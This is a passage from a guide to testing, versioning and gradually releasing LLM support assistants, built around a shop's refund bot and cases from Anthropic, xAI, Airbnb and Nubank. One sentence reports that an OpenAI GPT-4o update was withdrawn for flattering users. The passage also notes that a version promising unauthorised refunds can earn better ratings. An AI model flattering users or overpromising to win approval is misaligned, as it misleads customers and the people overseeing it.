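The shop's check on refund calls has the same weakness. If the connection to the refund tool breaks, a candidate can't issue any refunds, so it passes every case in which it should refuse one. A simple safeguard is to run two dummy versions through the whole test, one that returns an empty reply and one that always writes "I'll pass you to a colleague". If either passes more than a few cases beyond those that need a handover, the scoring is flawed.

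Wrong keys also go unnoticed in the cases that every version fails. Versions 12 and 13 both failed the same 78 core cases, and an expert should read these first. If 24 of these keys are wrong and the replies are acceptable, the true failure rates are 6% and 8% instead of 8% and 10%. The difference between the versions is still 2 points, so the margin gate gives the same result, but a fixed threshold could have blocked a good version.

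This kind of error matters more as the system improves. If 2% of the keys wrongly fail good replies, they account for a fifth of a 10% failure rate but half of a 4% rate. Other wrong keys pass bad replies. The expert can't find those by reading failures, so they also have to check a random sample of all the keys.

### Keeping a test set useful

Every remedy takes resources, mostly experts' time. The estimates below assume that writing or checking one key takes five minutes.

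A sealed set of 1,200 cases takes 100 hours to prepare. Someone outside the engineering team should keep it, open it only for a finished candidate, and report whether the candidate passed each gate. A much smaller set can be enough for a rough check. Hu and Tang found that 64 unseen cases removed the average bias from a reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred cases.

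The larger drawback of a sealed set is that the engineers cannot read its failures. If they need to, the shop has to move those cases to the development set and prepare replacements. Using the sealed set a few times to score candidates does little harm. Even if the shop used it to pick the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates, luck would add only about half a point to the winner's score.

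Refreshing part of the test set deals with ageing as well as overuse. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set fixed. They lock this core before each evaluation and do not alter it in response to a model's results. They also keep the questions private so that companies cannot tune their models to them. With the same split, the shop would keep 780 core cases and replace 420, which would take 35 hours per refresh. The shop would also have to replay the live version on the new cases, or it would be comparing scores from different tests.

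A core set of cases that never changes becomes less reliable with reuse. If the shop replaces the 420 oldest cases at each refresh, every case is gone after three refreshes, which also helps the shop respect the expiry dates that data protection requires. But it loses the long series of scores on identical cases. It can preserve some of that comparison by keeping version 12's instructions, articles and model so that it can rerun that version, for as long as the supplier offers the model.

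Auditing 100 randomly chosen keys takes about eight hours. If four are wrong, the share of wrong keys in the whole set is probably between 1% and 10%, which is enough to decide whether the rest need checking.

Comparing results with fresh traffic is the best way to check whether the core set still predicts anything, but a lower score on new conversations doesn't prove that the engineers have overfitted the old ones. The new conversations may be harder, like Recht's new images. The team should therefore run both the candidate and version 12 on the fresh cases and check whether the gap between them is as large as it is on the core set. If the candidate is 2.0 points better on the core set but only 0.4 points better on fresh cases, the other 1.6 points may come from tuning to the core set. With 1,200 cases in each set, the margin of error on that 1.6 is about 1.8 points, so one release isn't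 enough to tell. If the gain shrinks in the same way for four releases in a row, the shop should retire the core set.

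## Recording exactly what each version contains

These comparisons are valid only if "version 12" is the same system each time the shop runs it. If someone has edited a help article since the last run, or the supplier has replaced the model, the new score is for a different system with the same name. When the shop assembles a version, it therefore needs to record every part that can change a reply, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that record months later.

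### The record for version 13

Providers often offer the same model under a short name and a dated one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of coding habits that cause trouble in LLM software, gives the example of "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The short name is an alias that the provider can point at a newer model at any time, even if the customer's code stays the same. The shop should call the model by its dated name and record that name.

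The model is only one entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording enough to reconstruct what was live, including the prompts, settings, retrieval, tools and safety filters, and who has the authority to change or roll back the system. The shop's record for version 13 might look like this:

| Part | Version 13 | Changed since version 12? |
|---|---|---|
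| Model | model-b-2026-03-18, and the company that hosts it | Yes |
| Instructions | General file 31, refund file 9 | Refund file only |
| Example replies in the prompt | Set 4 | No |
| Help articles and search index | Copy of 2 April, index 77 | No |
| Tool definitions | Order lookup 5, refund call 3 | No |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 0.3, eight retrieved passages | No |
| Safety filters | Card-number filter 2 | No |
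| Application code | Release 508 | No |
| Test sets | Core set 3, refund set 2 | Same for both |
| Judge | Criteria 6, with the judge model's dated name | Same for both |
| Result | 120 of 1,200 core cases failed (version 12: 96) | |
| Decision | Failed the 2-point margin gate | |

"Refund file 9" identifies the instructions only if nobody can edit the file without renaming it. The shop should store the text itself along with its hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. An unchanged setting can also mislead, because "medium" reasoning effort may produce more or less thinking on a new model than on the old one.

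The record includes the test sets and the judge, even though customers don't receive them, because a change in either can affect the failure rate.

### From a live reply to its test scores

Some inputs to a reply differ for every customer, so they belong in the log of replies, not in the version record. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (2026), a database design for local government, links each message to the prompt template and model configuration that produced it, and stores the values that filled the template. The shop would also log the time, the retrieved passages, the tool results and the model name the provider's system returned.

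Suppose an agent reports that a version 13 draft promised a customer a refund by Friday, although the policy forbids promising a date. The log entry gives the version number, and the team can use that version's record to find its results on 720 refund cases. If the judge had flagged 30 replies for promising a date, the fault was visible before release, and the team can read those replies to see what they have in common.

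If the judge flagged none, the fault may be rare. Even with no breach in 720 cases, the rate could still be about 0.4%, or 17 refund conversations a week. Or the shop may have tested a different system from the one that wrote the draft. The team can check this by comparing the logged prompt and model name with the record. It can then run the same prompt through version 13 several times to see how often the promise reappears.

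### One version number or many

With a single version number for everything, the shop knows exactly what it tested. But if the whole prompt is one long file, it is hard to tell which edit caused a bad reply, and undoing the refund changes means cutting them out by hand.

Nubank gives separate version numbers to five components of its prompts: general instructions, step-by-step routines for particular problems, reply templates, tool descriptions, and a working memory of what the assistant has learned in the conversation. When a judge finds that the assistant skipped an address check, the team can trace the fault to one component and correct only that component.

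Gupta and colleagues also write that changing one step of a routine does not require testing the entire prompt again. This seems too optimistic, since the model reads all the components together, and their switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows that instructions and a model can fail in combination when neither is faulty alone. GPT-4.1 had inferred from context that it should look up the customer's data before replying. GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly and skipped the lookup unless the prompt required it. One added instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 assistant then did better on most measures. Nubank does run its full set of tests before any change of model.

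An edit to a shared component can also help one job and hurt another. The general-purpose rules that cut Qwen 2.5's citation passes from 26 to 9 were one of five prompts that Commey tested. These are the passes out of 30 for each task:

| Prompt | Llama 3: extracting data | Llama 3: citations | Llama 3: following instructions | Qwen 2.5: extracting data | Qwen 2.5: citations | Qwen 2.5: following instructions |
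|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 26 | 20 |
| With a short reminder to follow instructions | 0 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| With general rules after the task | 2 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 17 |
| With a full "improved" system prompt | 28 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| With guidance written to avoid conflicts | 29 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 21 | 23 |

A team that tested only data extraction would have released the full system prompt, although Qwen 2.5 lost ten of its 26 citation passes with it. Extraction improved so much partly because the basic prompt was weak. With that prompt, the models often wrapped the data in extra text, which counted as a failure.

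Commey wrote the last prompt to respect each task's requirements, but both models still got fewer citation passes than with the basic prompt. The differences are only three and five cases, so they could be due to chance.

The shop can number each part separately and also give each combination of parts its own version number. Version 13 is then a list of numbered parts, and its test scores apply only to that list. Changing even one line of any part creates version 14, which has to pass the gates as a whole. Six parts with two versions each make 64 possible combinations, and the shop has evidence only about the ones it has replayed.

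### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026 although the models behind it had not changed. The length instruction of 16 April was the last of three changes to the product:

| Date | Change | Models affected | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
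| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a fault | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| 16 April | Limits on the length of replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In this case its tests had detected the loss, and the company accepted slightly worse results on most tasks in exchange for much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually decided it had made the wrong trade-off.

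The second change was meant to make it quicker to resume a session after an hour's break. The software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a programming error made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, so users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the error because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

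The length instruction passed weeks of tests before a broader set revealed a 3% drop in scores for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which is another reason to test the assembled prompt.

To users, this looked like a general decline. Those who had chosen high effort themselves would not have noticed the first change, and the second did not affect those who never left a session for an hour. Both changes were active from 26 March to 7 April, so users were describing different problems at the same time. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active, at least for people who had installed the update. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

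Many of its own staff were less likely to notice the fault because they used builds meant for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the fault in most command-line sessions even when engineers tried the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

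Some of the most detailed outside evidence came from a user's own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms match. InfoQ also reports complaints that Anthropic had changed the instructions without telling anyone, and one user's claim that the length limits were still there after Anthropic announced their removal. A public version history could have shown whether the limits had been removed.

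Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. Besides the broad evaluations for each model, it has promised to keep measuring the effect of individual lines in the instructions, to apply changes written for one model only to that model, and to release risky changes gradually. It has also built tools that make changes to the instructions easier to review and audit.

One of the first two changes was to a setting and the other was to application code. A shop that recorded only its model and instructions would have missed both, which is why version 13's record has a row for each.

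### Who may change the instructions

A version record is also reliable only if edits are controlled. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions that xAI's chatbot Grok used for its replies on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process.

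xAI began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company promised checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without a review, and a team to watch for bad replies around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February.

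Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice a change if the published text is the text in use, but checks matter more because publication cannot prevent a change. In the shop, a second person should approve each edit, and the release software should block any instructions whose hash differs from the approved one. A written rule gives little protection if anyone with a password can bypass it.

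### What the provider can change

The shop controls its own files but not the provider's model, and a dated name fixes the model only until the provider retires it. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list compiled from the providers' notices, shows that Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stop on 30 November, which gave customers two months to build, test and release a replacement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October shutdown covered customers' fine-tuned models as well as dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". The version record should include the model's retirement date, because the shop can't replay or restore a version once its model is gone.

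Requests to a retired model do not always return an error. According to the same Japanese list, from 1 December 2026 Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charge that model's price. The shop would still receive replies, but from a model it had never tested, and it might notice only if it logged the name of the model that answered.

In an early and much-cited study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found large changes on several tasks. These were openly different versions, so the study is not evidence of changes under a fixed name. The same paper describes a more relevant test from 2026, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the provider could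 redirect to a different version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models change under names that should stay fixed. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one model at one host, and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which any company can download and host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

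Two of the hosts they asked said they could not share details, and two did not answer, so outsiders don't know what most of the changes were. The method also cannot show whether replies got worse, but its results do suggest that the choice of host matters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study that also suggests this, found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One host confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

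The system that runs a model can also change while the model stays the same. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several hosts of the model Kimi K2 and compared the replies statistically. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, showed no change, while DeepInfra's seemed to change at nearly every check. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed that a detected change followed a hardware switch after a machine had failed.

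Serving faults can seriously degrade a model's replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August 2025, its software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made the replies worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. For customers who reached the model through Amazon's service, the peak was 0.18%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad replies. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

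Identical requests can produce different replies even without a fault or an update. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open model, with randomness set to zero, received the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

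The cause is how busy the server is. It processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. With calculation routines that ignore the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A company that runs its own model can choose the slower method, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

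The shop can notice changes by running the live version on the same 200 cases each week and counting how many verdicts differ from a stored first run. If 5% differ when nothing has changed, the shop would expect about 10 differences a week. An alarm set at 18 or more would go off by chance about once every year and a half. It would nearly always catch a change that affected 15% of verdicts, and would catch one that affected 10% about seven times in ten.

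The judge is usually a rented model too, so an alarm does not show whether the judge or the system that writes the replies has changed. To find out, the team can have the judge score the stored replies again. If the verdicts shift by more than they usually do between runs, the judge has probably changed, and the team should check it against the experts' labels before using its scores. If they don't, the team should look at the system that writes the replies. Because either one can change over time, the team should also replay the live version and the candidate in the same week instead of comparing the candidate with a score from months ago.

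## Releasing a new version in stages

The head of customer service approves version 13 even though it failed its margin gate, because the supplier is withdrawing the model behind version 12. The approval requires human agents to check version 13's drafts. The shop still releases it gradually, because a replay cannot show how the software performs on a busy Monday, what agents do with the new drafts or how customers react to the replies.

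### Shadow run

During a shadow run, the software sends each new customer message to both versions, but agents see only version 12's suggestion. Version 13 has to handle this week's questions and today's order data at the rate customers write. The team may find that replies take 14 seconds at the busiest hour, or that the new model exceeds the supplier's limit on requests per minute. A replay can miss both problems because it runs at its own pace on stored data.

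A shadow run can also cover far more conversations than a canary. If a breach occurs once in 10,000 conversations, shadowing all 40,000 conversations in a week has a 98% chance of producing at least one breach, compared with 18% for a week-long canary at 5% of traffic. To find any breaches, the shop would run its automatic checks and its judge on every reply and have experts read the flagged ones, plus a random sample of the rest. The shop also pays for two models that week.

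Version 13 may look up live data during the run but must not change anything, so its refund calls go to the same stand-in as in the replay. Both versions should run at the same moment, because if an agent grants a refund and version 13 checks the order a minute later, it finds the refund already paid and writes a different reply.

Customers still respond to version 12 during a shadow run, so it tests version 13 one reply at a time, as the replay does.

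### Drafts that agents approve

Next, a few agents start working with version 13's drafts. The team learns whether they use the drafts, what they change and what they have to look up themselves. The agents can also correct mistakes before they reach the customer. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine.

Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered by hand, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's replies without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. According to Mass General Brigham, where most of the team worked, 58.3% of the model's replies were acceptable without editing. But 7.1% could have endangered the patient if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have put the patient at risk of death, most often because the reply did not urge the patient to get immediate care. Since 0.6% of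 100 replies is not a whole number, these percentages are presumably shares of the doctors' assessments, and the 0.6% may represent only one or two assessments.

The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written themselves. The doctors may have kept material they found useful, but a draft can also influence what its editor writes. Someone who starts from a draft that omits a warning may not think to add it.

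Those risk figures describe the drafts before editing, and many errors can survive editing. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, add that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the false statements. They also cite a 2026 study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure they consider optimistic.

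Agents who come to trust the suggestions after seeing good ones may catch fewer of the bad ones. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the exact rates won't carry over to customer support, but the shop should not assume that agents who check carefully in the first week will still do so in the tenth week.

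Hospital pilots provide less evidence about missed errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems. Clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average, and reply times did not change significantly in the pilots. None of the studies involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a pilot, so they could not track what happened to those patients afterwards.

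An automatic check can support the agent, but it also misses errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a language model check drafts written for real patients at Stanford. The model could compare each draft with up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies. In a sample of 100 drafts, chosen to include many that the software had flagged, a physician found errors in 57 and the checker found errors in 36. The checker's error labels matched the physician's exactly in 50 cases, up from 33 when it had no past replies.

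If the shop's agents catch faulty drafts at the same rate as the physicians, they will stop about a third of them. With 2,000 drafts a week, version 13 would produce about 200 faulty ones, and about 133 would reach customers. Version 12 would produce 160, and about 107 would reach customers. The shop can measure its own agents' catch rate in a training session that uses old conversations and includes a few deliberately faulty drafts, with sending disabled.

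Agents' edits are useful evidence, but the amount of editing is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that researchers often measure edit distance, which counts the characters that differ between the draft and the sent reply. Changing "can" to "can't" adds only two characters but may prevent a wrongly promised refund, while cutting a long greeting can change fifty characters without correcting an error.

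Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on the Dartmouth study of AI-drafted replies, which covered 146,000 real conversations. The drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions, or contained irrelevant or inaccurate details. An agent would edit a draft for any of these reasons, but each needs a different fix, so the shop should sort edits by what changed, such as a fact, a promise, a missing point or the tone. If agents edit version 13's drafts less than version 12's, experts should read some of the unedited ones before anyone concludes that the drafts have improved.

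### Choosing the customers for a canary

In a canary test, a small random share of customers gets version 13. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canary testing as a controlled experiment that assigns users at random to the current software or a newer candidate. Comparing this week with last week gives much weaker evidence, because a courier strike could raise complaints whichever version the shop used.

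The shop should assign a version to each customer rather than to each message. If each message independently had a 5% chance of going to version 13, about 23% of customers who wrote five messages would get at least one reply from it. Such a customer might get a request from version 12 for a photo of a broken kettle, then a refund offer from version 13 that doesn't mention the photo. If the customer complained the following week, the shop couldn't tell which version was responsible.

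The software can combine each customer's account number with the name of the release and convert the result into a number from 0 to 99. Customers with 0 to 4 get version 13. Those with 5 to 9 form a comparison group of equal size, which gets version 12 like everyone else. A customer who writes again next week stays in the same group. Each release has a different name, so customers get new numbers each time and the same people do not test every new version.

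When the team compares the groups, it should count every customer assigned to version 13, even if the version produced no suggestion. Otherwise a version that fails to answer difficult questions would look better than one that attempts them. The screen should also not show agents which version wrote a draft, since some may distrust anything labelled new.

### What to watch

Some signs of trouble appear within minutes and others take weeks:

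| Signal | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors and slow replies | Within minutes | A fast reply can still be wrong |
| Edited and discarded drafts | The same day | Agents edit for tone and miss some errors |
| Handovers to a person | The same day | They can fall because customers can't reach anyone |
| Thumbs-up ratings | The same day | Few customers vote, and they vote early |
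| Reopened cases | Within a week or two | Some customers give up instead |
| Complaints | After days or weeks | They are rare, and many concern the product |

A version that promises too much can get better ratings than one that follows the policy. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, a customer whose lamp broke after 45 days may give a thumbs-up to "You'll have a full refund by Friday" but will probably complain the following week. Ratings can also mislead a company on a much larger scale. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did well in live trials in 2025, but the company then withdrew it for flattering users.

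Handovers may fall because the new version solves more problems or because it fails to hand over customers who ask for a person. The team can distinguish these causes by reading conversations in which the customer asked for a person and did not get one, and by checking whether more cases are being reopened.

Handovers also affect satisfaction scores. Suppose an assistant that sends its own replies handles 80 easy conversations, with 90% of customers satisfied, and 20 hard ones, with 40% satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 80%. If the next version hands all the hard conversations to people, satisfaction with the assistant rises to 90%, even though none of its answers has improved. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off at Nubank and track satisfaction together with the share of customers helped without a person.

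A judge can score the canary's replies every day, but it may overlook what they leave out. Fox and colleagues removed facts from clinical notes and tested whether judges scored the damaged note below the intact one. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, eight judge designs scored 0.50 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered a fact. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one. The shop can do the same with its lists of required points, for example by checking whether a reply states who pays the return postage.

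The threshold at which a judge flags a note may also need adjusting for live traffic. In the constructed test, the fact-by-fact check wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. On real notes from commercial products, the same rule flagged 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a team that expected 3% would have far more flags to review than it had planned for.

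### How long a canary takes

About 2% of the shop's conversations lead to a complaint, and the team wants to notice if version 13 raises this to 3%. The number of conversations it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 conversations per group. At 5% of traffic, version 13 gets 2,000 conversations a week, so the canary takes nearly two weeks.

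The team could save time by comparing version 13 conversations with all the conversations that still use version 12. It would then need only about 2,400 conversations with version 13, which would take a little over eight days. Two full weeks are still safer, because Mondays differ from Saturdays and complaints arrive late. Small changes, such as a rise from 2% to 2.5%, take much longer to detect, in this case almost seven weeks with equal groups.

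The share of traffic determines how quickly the evidence arrives. This table assumes an equal comparison group and a real rise in complaints from 2% to 3%:

| Share on version 13 | Conversations a week | Time to detect the rise | Extra complaints a week | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 breach does not occur in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 9.6 weeks | 4 | 67% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1.9 weeks | 20 | 14% |
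| 20% | 8,000 | 3.3 days | 80 | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 1.3 days | 200 | less than 0.1% |

In every row, the shop receives about 38 extra complaints before it has enough evidence of the rise, because detecting it takes 3,800 conversations with version 13 whatever the size of the canary. A smaller canary helps mainly when customers complain some time after the mistake. If they complain five days after a bad reply, version 13 will already have handled another 1,400 conversations at a 5% share, but more than 14,000 at 50%.

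The last column concerns breaches the shop does not tolerate at all, such as showing one customer another's address. If one happens in every 1,000 conversations on average, the chance that none occurs is 14% in the first week at 5% and 2% over two weeks. Someone also has to notice a breach when it occurs, so a first week with no reported breaches is weak evidence that they do not happen.

### Checking the results every day

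The calculation assumes that the team checks the complaint figures once, at the end. In practice, somebody will check them every morning, and each check is another opportunity for a large difference to appear by chance. If the two versions are equally good and the team stops the canary on the first day that the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm over two weeks is about 22%.

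The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks of the results and use a threshold stricter than 5% at each one. With one check after each week, the O'Brien-Fleming method from clinical trials requires a p-value below about 0.5% the first time and 4.8% the second. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and still lets the team stop early if version 13 is much worse.

Sequential tests go further and let the team look as often as it likes. A simple one works like a bet against the claim that the versions are equal:

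1. Start with a score of 1.
2. When a customer on version 13 complains, multiply the score by 1.2.
3. When a customer in the equal comparison group complains, multiply it by 0.8.
4. Stop the canary if the score reaches 20.

If the versions are equally good, each complaint is as likely to come from one group as from the other, so the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If version 13 raises complaints from 2% to 3%, the score reaches 20 after about 150 complaints on average, or about a week and a half. If complaints triple to 6%, the score reaches 20 in less than two days. Each customer should count only once, because repeated complaints from one person could otherwise stop the release.

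Netflix uses more general tests of this kind for its software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests have caught bugs and slowdowns, and that software can stop a bad release without an engineer watching. The tests compare whole distributions as well as averages. For the shop, such a comparison would reveal a version that answers most messages slightly faster but makes a tenth of customers wait a minute.

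Some problems, such as a customer seeing someone else's order, are serious enough that one confirmed case should stop the canary without a statistical test. The team should widen the release only at the planned time, even if complaints fall on the third day, because a fall that early is as likely to be chance as a rise.

### Widening the release

If the canary goes well, the shop might move from 5% to 20%, then 50%, then everyone. Larger shares reveal problems with rare subjects and with heavy load. A subject that comes up 40 times a week would reach the new version only about twice a week at 5%, compared with about 20 times at 50%.

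The shop can also widen the release one region or language at a time. This limits the damage if, for example, version 13 misstates the return rules in one country. But if every French customer gets version 13 and every German customer gets version 12, a difference in complaints may be due to the countries rather than the versions. Each region therefore needs its own comparison group of randomly chosen customers who stay on version 12.

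Widening the release by subject suits version 13 because the shop rewrote its refund instructions. The shop could release the version for delivery and product questions first and for refunds last. The software must then choose the version based on the customer's first message and keep it for the whole conversation, even if a question about a late parcel turns into a refund request. Version 13 will therefore handle some refund conversations from the first stage, and the team should score them separately.

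Keeping a small group of customers on version 12 for a few weeks after most have moved is useful because some effects, such as customers no longer ordering, take that long to appear. This is possible only while the supplier still runs that version's model.

### Airbnb's migration

Airbnb followed much of this process when it replaced its support assistant in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that the company first tried the new system's decision model with information that other software had already gathered, then let the model choose what to look up. The old system stayed available throughout.

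Airbnb first ran the old and new systems on real requests, with only the old one answering. On a fixed set of about 1,000 customer messages, the new assistant met the requirements for launch, although it scored lower than the old one on correctness, groundedness and style. It scored about the same on solving the problem (84.4% against 83.9%) and slightly higher on deciding when to involve a person (97.3% against 96.3%).

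The replay also showed a trade-off in identifying which reservation a customer meant. When the old system picked a reservation, it was right only 8.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the new one. But the new system found only 67.3% of the reservations it should have picked, down from 75.2%. Airbnb then examined 6,945 messages for which the old system had shown a reservation or listing and the new one had chosen none. The new system gave a fully correct answer to just under half of these, a weakness hidden by an overall correctness score near 92%.

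Next, 28 reviewers examined 1,173 conversations with the new system. At this stage, Airbnb held back the development snapshot that failed its risk gate despite passing the accuracy checks. Airbnb also had testers attack the new system, then checked whether 24 of the problems they found also occurred in the old one. All 24 did, which suggests that the new design did not introduce them, but that does not make them acceptable.

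The live trial assigned users at random. At the 5% stage it had 1,328 people on the old system and 1,346 on the new one:

| Measure | Old system | New system | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard escalations: replies that pass the user to a person on request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −2.5 points (−4.1 to −0.9) |
| Soft escalations: replies that offer to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% | −7.1 points (−8.1 to −5.8) |
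| Actual handovers to a person | 8.56% | 8.20% | Roughly steady |

Both kinds of escalation fell, as the replay had predicted, but the number of actual handovers hardly changed. The first two rows alone could therefore mislead a manager into expecting much less work for human agents. Zhao and colleagues take the handover figure as evidence that the new assistant was not keeping customers from human help. The steady total is reassuring, but it does not prove that the right customers reached a human agent.

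In Airbnb's early trial, the share of users who solved their problem without help from a person rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. Airbnb rightly did not treat this as an established gain. Over a longer period, with about 139,000 support sessions in each group, the gain was about 1.8 points and clearly not due to chance. The early estimate was almost three times the later one, although the two figures use different units. The early trial would have needed about 20,000 users per group to reduce its margin of error to 1.8 points.

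Airbnb's breakdown by language treats every message as independent, although one user may have sent several, so the true intervals are probably wider. This hardly matters for English, where hard escalations fell by much more than the margin of error. For Spanish and French combined, the interval ran from a fall of 0.4 points to a fall of 3.6, so a wider one could include no change.

### Nubank's live results and its offline scores

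Airbnb's replay correctly predicted one kind of behaviour for one release. Nubank compared offline and live results over several releases of its card-delivery assistant (an earlier section describes the assistant's judges). Gupta and colleagues launched each variant at 1% of traffic before increasing its share. Nubank has more than 100 million customers, so 1% of its traffic contains far more conversations than 1% of the shop's.

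The first version, V0, could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions, up to V10, added a step-by-step routine, access to delivery data and the ability to order a replacement card. Nubank measured satisfaction with a survey asking how likely customers were to recommend the service. The score is the percentage of enthusiastic answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones.

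Versions that failed fewer offline checks generally got better satisfaction scores. V8 and V10 had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than V0's and satisfaction scores about 37 points higher. V6 barely improved offline, and its satisfaction score hardly changed. The share of customers helped without a person also rose, by 29 points in the final result, so the assistant did not raise its satisfaction score simply by handing difficult cases to people.

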